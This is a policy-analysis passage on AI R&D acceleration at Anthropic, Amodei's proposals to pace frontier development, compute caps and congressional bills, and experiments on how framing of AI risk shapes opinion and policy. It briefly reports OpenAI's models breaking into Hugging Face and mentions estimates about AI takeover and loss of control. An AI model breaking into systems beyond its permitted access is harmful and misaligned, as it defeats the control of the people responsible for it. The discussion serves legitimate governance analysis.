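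METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

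METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. If speed is the problem, keeping such information secret is a safety measure. It also protects a commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities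 and safety.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated what a doubling would mean for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in steps:

- Models improve through more training computation and better algorithms. If the first hasn't sped up and overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Allowing for doubt about the doubling itself, she uses a range of two to three times.
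- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Her simple model gives the two equal weight, so progress rises with the square root of each. With no extra computing power, researchers would need to get 2² to 3², or four to nine, times as much done.
- Each discovery is harder to make than the last, which raises her estimate to about ten.

The estimate fits the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but it depends heavily on the assumed weights. If researchers' work had a weight of two-thirds instead of half, the second step would give a speed-up of about three to five times. Cotra herself calls the result very uncertain.

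### When did Anthropic cross its own line?

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy measures the speed of progress, whereas California's law measures catastrophe in deaths and dollars. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version described more than a doubling as plausible, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models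 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Letting a forecast trigger a warning is sensible, because waiting for certainty would make the warning too late. The wording also let the company say it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report was wrong. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the public data could not have shown whether the true figure was above or below two.

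### Amodei's plan

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei co-wrote, proposed better design as the remedy for accidents. In September 2026, as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that prevention could no longer keep up. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly and use the time wisely.

In late November he turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

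1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, internal use or training.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone can use it to improve future models.
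5. A qualified agency stops companies from passing set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

In the first three principles, the problem is that companies know more than the public and judge their own risks. These principles would make sense even if progress were slow. The fourth addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one, and the fifth makes the permitted speed of development depend on safeguards.

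Suppose a new model would let researchers do two days' work in one. If they must wait 60 days to use it, they do 60 days' work in that time instead of 120, and making up the difference at the new speed takes 30 days. If the model made them ten times as fast, the same wait would set them back 54 days. The rule therefore delays research more as AI becomes more useful for it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a more detailed model of many successive improvements. He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company could perhaps avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly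 greater" than the last.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure. That would fit Amodei's view that competition makes companies hurry. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues.

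### A pause, a prohibition and a managed pace

| | Pause (2023) | Prohibition (2025) | Managed pace (Amodei, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Only steps that are too fast or too poorly guarded |
| When it ends | After six months or more | When scientists broadly agree and the public strongly supports it | No set end; regulators adjust it |
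| What someone must verify | That nobody is training a larger model | That no project is heading for superintelligence | What companies use their models for, and how good their safeguards are |
| What it assumes about China | Every key developer joins | Every capable country eventually joins | America can slow down without losing its lead |

The pause is the easiest to verify, because the largest training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. A prohibition is harder to verify, since nobody knows in advance which run would produce superintelligence. Inspectors would have to enforce a substitute, such as a limit on computation, set low enough to leave a margin for error.

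Under a managed pace, AI data centers keep running and inspectors must monitor how they are used. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. They would then cap the share used for capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

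An auditor can count chips, but someone still has to decide which research counts as capabilities research. Safety and capabilities research are hard to separate, as Ren and colleagues found with safety benchmarks. A company can call training a model to follow instructions more reliably safety research, while a rival calls it product improvement. Amodei's waiting period depends on the same distinction, because Anthropic's version bars a new model only from research aimed at improving capabilities. The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have been a useful trial of drawing that distinction.

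Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computation because thresholds reward companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the caps. Given the state of risk assessment, he expects any decision to block a model to involve contested judgement, although he agrees that the government should have the power to block models.

The disagreement about China is mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then try to negotiate. If that failed, America would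 resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead over China. If safety research needs six extra months, a US law could provide them while keeping the lead. If it needs six years, only an agreement with China could provide that much time. People who oppose such an agreement are therefore relying on the shorter estimate being right.

### Three bills in Congress

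*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which fits Amodei's view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

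| Proposal | What distinguishes it | The problem it implies |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The government lacks an office that can examine models and act on what it finds |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A dangerous product can reach the public before anyone outside the company has cleared it |
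| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Danger builds up inside companies, other people bear the cost, and progress may be too fast |

Only the SAFE AI Act clearly treats the speed of development as a problem. Approval before release suits a model that might help a customer build a weapon, but it comes late for a model that a company uses only internally, to build a successor. The power to block dangerous models might partly fill that gap.

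Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration compounds, puts the arrival of superintelligence within a year. She may be badly wrong, but people who introduce a bill because they think progress is too fast should worry about its start date. Any of the three bills would also need the signature of President Trump, whose orders have favoured voluntary agreements.

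### Capture, cures and rivals

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*. He was accusing a leading company of wanting rules that hold back its competitors. Others had been suspicious before then. In June, Anthropic called for a pause days after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing, and Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who thought the big companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement.

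METR's findings answer part of Riedl's complaint because they come from outsiders, although these outsiders relied on evidence the public can't see. The plan offers mixed evidence of regulatory capture. Large companies can afford embedded evaluators more easily than small ones, but a waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, because its rivals can catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that complying with regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking a favorable law would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

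Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei for a different reason. He agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and he points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company is winning the race. He does not want the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banks heed their examiners because the government can impose serious penalties. This was a strong objection to September's voluntary arrangement. The November plan partly answers it by giving the government power to block training, if Congress agrees.

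A slower pace also delays AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI were going to end a disease that kills 120,000 people a year, a three-month delay would mean 30,000 more deaths. But how much is lost depends on what the rule restricts. During a waiting period, biologists could still use the new model to look for drugs, and would have to wait longer only for later models. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, customers would have more computing power than before.

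The oldest objection is that rivals won't slow down. It is also part of the case for a law, which would bind all American companies at once. In June, a person quoted in Scientific American thought that Elon Musk "would never slow down", even leaving China aside. By September, Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's essay, though that didn't commit him to slowing down. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. That argument would fail if Chinese companies caught up and could set their own pace.

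### Too little, too late?

Some critics object that a managed pace would barely slow AI development. In September, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but that the only safe option was to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 rather than 50. He supposes that reaching dangerous levels might take six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days, less than three months.

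Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay an explosion in AI's abilities by about a year, which they expect to be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to negotiate a more durable agreement. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's legislative principles but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

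These critics are right that the value of a delay depends on how people use it, and this applies to long delays too. If a company spends a two-year pause designing its next model on paper, it may end up as badly prepared as before and in a greater hurry. Leicht similarly argues against a pause because the world might resume in a worse position. But a modest rule can also give regulators practice, which is partly why Lifland, who wants far more than 14 days, still welcomes Anthropic's experiment.

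### Who owns the car

Häggström and Amodei argue about how fast AI should be developed, but neither the pace nor a waiting period changes who owns it. If every frontier company slowed by half, the same few companies would own the best models, and their shareholders would still receive the profits. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop needing people, which could happen at any speed. A slower pace gives voters longer to respond, but they would have to use the time for taxes, competition law or public ownership, none of which is among Amodei's five principles.

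Harm from systems already in use is also easy to overlook. The housing office's model is old, and delaying its successors will not reopen the four hundred families' files. Larsen and Dean's remedy could even lead to more decisions like the ones in those files, because the computing power taken from research would mostly go to serving customers, including housing offices. Ordinary liability, which Amodei defends, would help the families more than his speed limit would, provided that they could find a lawyer and prove that somebody had been careless.

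## Does the framing cause the choice of remedy?

People who think AI is developing too fast propose waiting periods, and people who think it treats tenants unjustly propose a right of appeal. The definitions match the remedies, but they would match just as well if people had chosen the remedy first and then a definition to suit it.

Some critics blame talk of human extinction for the hype and investment around AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation that reverses cause and effect: ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

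### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A government or company might adopt a remedy because of the framing, its own interests, events, or advances in AI capabilities. Each cause should leave different evidence.

| Main cause | When the remedy should arrive | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | After people adopt the definition, even if little else has changed | Whatever the definition covers, including parts that are awkward for those who adopted it |
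| Interests | When power changes hands, or when the choosers have something to gain | Measures that cost the choosers little or hurt their rivals |
| Events | Soon after an accident, attack or scandal | Protection against the same thing happening again |
| AI's abilities | Soon after models gain a new ability | Controls on that ability, even in countries that define the problem differently |

Suppose a city declares in January that automated housing refusals are a matter of justice. In March, the supplier of the city's housing model releases a version that closes files without asking a clerk. In April, a newspaper prints the story of one family the model refused. In May, a month before the mayor faces an election, the city gives tenants a right to appeal housing refusals. Timing can't settle which of these events mattered, but the scope of the right might help. If it covers only refusals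 like the one in the newspaper, the story probably shaped it. If it also covers refusals by clerks, which nobody had complained about, the January declaration looks more important.

The causes can also work together. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* advises drafting regulations that politicians would reject today, so that the drafts are ready when an incident raises concern. The incident would then determine when a government acts, and whoever wrote the draft would greatly influence what the government does.

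### Do stories of extinction crowd out present harms?

Experiments can isolate the effect of framing because researchers randomly assign messages to readers and keep everything else the same. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments to test the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction.

They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

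The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The figures in the last column are adjusted for the number of tests, and a low figure means the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
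| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

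The drop of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk without reliably making them less worried about anything else. In the third experiment, people in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

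However, participants in this test rated each danger separately, so they could give both nine out of ten, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which are what critics of AI safety mostly complain about.

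### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they looked for messages that would do it. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person had to pick the most and least compelling.

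Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's summary says the existential risk messages did worst in every demographic group, but they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but doesn't show whether any of them works, because even someone who would never sign a petition has to pick a favourite. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, since many thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may therefore not be the best at getting people to act.

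Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches about AI regulation did not rise much after the 2023 statement on extinction or Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot. Search data are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, but this pattern fits the view that events drive interest in regulation better than the view that framing does.

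Changing the vocabulary alone seems to have little effect on people's views about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles that either described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", or avoided such terms. The wording made no substantial difference to views on subjects such as losing control of AI or the value of safety tests. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did change. The experiment didn't test words such as "safety" and "security", but the result gives some reason to doubt that swapping one for the other would change many minds.

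A longer argument can have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% at a public talk and discussion at Harvard. The estimates rose least among people who already knew the subject. But the attendees had chosen to come to an evening event on AI risk, and the study had no comparison group.

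### From worry to support for a policy

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked whether framing changes what people want governments to do. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a statement in which an invented politician promised that AI would create jobs, warned that it would destroy them, or gave both sides, while the rest read no statement.

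The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts. The two opposing statements did have clearly different effects on support for some policies, such as a tax on robots. Mostly, though, reading that AI would destroy jobs made people more likely to want politicians to act but had little effect on which policies they favored.

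About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so people had heard a lot of other political news.

Other experiments have found larger effects on specific measures:

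- **Banning AI in schools:** Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, told some parents of teenagers about a study in which students who had used unrestricted AI later did almost 20% worse in quantitative reasoning without it. Of these parents, 57% would have preferred a ban for all students, compared with 44% of the others.
- **Regulation and subsidies:** Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a favourable account of AI's effects on the environment made Americans less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

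The parents who read about the study were willing to pay as much as the others for an AI subscription for their own child. Both groups would pay about $11 more when the share of other teenagers in their state who used AI rose from 20% to 80%. The parents were in much the same position as the AI companies' employees who asked for a collective slowdown while continuing to compete. A stronger warning lowered what parents would pay, but they still responded to what other families were doing.

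The available options can also matter more than the message. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters whether to ban a new local data center. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a center built without any AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. These answers are consistent, because the second question offered a better alternative, but whoever chooses which two options reach a vote can decide which one wins.

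### When an event does the persuading

Expert warnings may persuade people less than events that have already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which liberals and conservatives registered their reactions as they listened to arguments for regulation. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, a new script described how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and catastrophe began to seem plausible to people who had dismissed it as scaremongering.

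The new script also made other changes, such as admitting that the dangers sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may not fully explain the result. The report also gives no numbers. Most of the participants had never heard of the break-in until Engagious told them about it. An event can change public opinion only if people hear about it, and whoever tells them has to choose which details to include. This makes the effects of events and framing hard to separate, even in a focus group.

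In the July groups, people supported six policies, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The catastrophic framing may therefore not have been needed to win their support. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but accepted specific measures.

### Why a change in opinion may not change the law

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. They varied the proposals' features at random to measure how much each one mattered. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This difference was roughly four times the difference between government and company control, or between international and national rules. The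 survey measured public preferences, which governments often don't follow.

Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly, yet Lundgren and Tallberg consider American policy, which emphasizes innovation, the furthest from what people wanted. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a similar result from a February 2026 poll of 1,741 voters, who consistently chose regulation even when the question included a warning that America might lose its lead.

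One likely reason for the gap is that people hold these opinions but don't care much about them. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the public ranks AI below problems such as war and unemployment. When an issue ranks low, officials and organised interests can more easily decide it among themselves.

Direct evidence on politicians is rare. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators on behalf of a think tank, varying the contents at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. Some stressed economic competition and others ethics (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories drew 34% more engagement,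 and expert information 28% more, than an email that only introduced the think tank.

Economic and ethical framings drew equal engagement, which is evidence against the view that the choice between them decides what politicians pay attention to. But Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on a link and by registration for or attendance at an online seminar, not by votes. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared and didn't include a catastrophic framing.

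### What candidates discussed and what bills cover

According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties in the November 2026 US midterms campaigned on jobs lost to AI, utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These themes reflected public concerns. In a pre-election survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, and 41% of workers worried about losing their jobs or some of their hours to AI.

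The three leading bills on frontier AI would each let the government block dangerous models, but none addresses electricity costs. If campaign framing directly produced legislation, Congress's most prominent AI bills should focus more on the issues raised in campaign speeches.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because frontier bills are by definition about the most capable models, and other laws can deal with utilities and child safety. Members of the outgoing Congress also drafted these three bills, so the new Congress could still take up the voters' concerns when it meets in January. Trippenbach and colleagues think anger about jobs or chatbots could create demand for structural measures such as testing and independent audits, which would also help against extreme risks. They admit that politicians might instead settle for something shallow, like an age limit.

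Electoral interests may have changed more than the framing did. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. A member of Congress who had been afraid of industry money could conclude that it was less of a threat, without changing their view of the risks of AI.

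### Britain, February 2025

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris AI summit. Meyer (2025) describes the week's events in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Then Peter Kyle announced the new name and said the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy".

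This timing favours an explanation based on interests. Kyle announced no AI disaster that week and no new model ability that would justify a different name, and neither would have been a reason to stop studying bias. Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump, which is plausible but is an inference from the sequence of events. Whittlestone lists other possible reasons why governments' interest waned between the Bletchley and Paris summits, including competing priorities and changes of government. Labour had already been in power for seven months, so the change of government can't explain why the announcement came that week.

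The institute's later work is a better test of the framing. If the word "security" had determined what the institute worked on, research on losing control of AI should have shrunk, because that danger doesn't require an attacker. The institute's research agenda later showed that this research had continued, although Meyer had written that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok.

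The institute had once invited grant applications on subjects such as how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services, but its first fund under the new name left those subjects out. Kyle's decision to exclude bias seems to have changed the institute's work much more than the new name did.

### Washington, June 2026

The Trump administration adopted stronger measures in June 2026, after models had become much better at finding software flaws. Its definition of the problem had put cybersecurity first for a year by then, so the definition can't explain why officials acted in June rather than in January. The models' new abilities explain the timing better. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face doesn't explain it, because the company only confirmed the break-in in July.

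The framing is more useful for explaining what officials did. They planned a classified test of cyber abilities and restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, as one would expect from people who saw AI as a national security question. They did not require tests for discrimination or loss of control.

Britain's institute was also alarmed by what an earlier Mythos model could do, and the British government responded with an open letter to businesses. The American and British governments faced models with similar abilities and had put "security" or national security at the centre of their policy, yet their remedies were very different. The simplest reason is that Anthropic is an American company, and only Washington could use export controls against it. A government's powers may limit its remedies as much as its definition of the problem does.

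Interests may also explain part of the American response, if officials wanted to punish Anthropic for trying to limit military use of its models.

### Who gets the meetings and the grants

Lobbying is harder to study than public opinion because much of it happens in private. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, including ten with Google, 12 were with civil society and one was with academics.

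These figures show who had access, but not what they gained from it. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act that year, and the final law gave developers of general-purpose models duties that the Commission's original proposal had not included. Companies may still have succeeded in weakening those duties.

*Regulating AI* (2026) comes closer to connecting industry's access with the content of policy reports. It examines reports by American state policy committees where industry had a disproportionate voice. The reports treated AI as both revolutionary and unavoidable, and hardly mentioned slowing its adoption or refusing it. When they discussed biased algorithms, they reduced the problem to a need for risk assessments, which companies that sell AI can accept much more easily than a refusal to buy.

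Framing and interests may both help explain the remedy in cases like this. If companies persuade a committee that AI is unavoidable, the committee will look for ways to manage it, and the framing will have helped cause the remedy. But the companies' interests would explain why the committee heard that framing so often. To separate their effects, researchers would need committees that heard from industry just as much but defined the problem differently.

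Funders have the clearest influence over research. Christiano's call for proposals, for instance, required applicants to explain how their work would reduce existential risk. The CeSIA essay argues that funders have also kept the field out of politics by rewarding research over advocacy. It estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. It says that funders want new ideas and treat a second group making the same case to officials as a waste of money, although officials often need to hear something from several people before they believe it. The essay's author acknowledges that they would benefit from more money for advocacy.

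### Is political will what's missing?

The essay's main claim is that governments already know enough to reduce the risk but lack the will. One example is DNA synthesis screening, the practice of checking orders for genetic material that could help someone make a weapon. America's AI Action Plan mentions it, but it is still not compulsory. The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks a list of about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, if companies had the time and were willing to carry them out.

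According to the essay, officials don't act because few of them have ever had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Its author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one, though no survey supports that estimate. The evidence on civil society is better. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". At a recent G7 meeting, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda, and the ministers' declaration left out loss of control.

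If this account is right, framing matters a great deal, because officials can't choose a remedy for a danger they have never heard of. But the essay's evidence suggests that changing their minds would be slow. It cites a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion known, which changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Even with strong political will, officials can't control superintelligent machines if nobody has invented a way to do it. The essay acknowledges this, but replies that political will could allow more time to look for one.

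AI models' new abilities gave officials a reason to act, but the officials' existing view of the problem helped decide what they did. In June 2026, the American government had plenty of political will, but used it to keep models from foreigners. The essay similarly complains that Claude Fable 5 briefly got policymakers' attention but left them worried about the wrong risks.

Some practitioners would rather not argue about the problem. Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce AI risks and also serve a goal politicians already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks. The Engagious focus groups suggest this could work, since people supported the same six measures for different reasons.

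The CeSIA essay describes how far this approach can go. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for international limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. To avoid putting officials off, they referred to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA argued for naming the risks and eventually refused to sign. An official who cares only about online fraud could agree with the whole submission and would probably propose a remedy for fraud.
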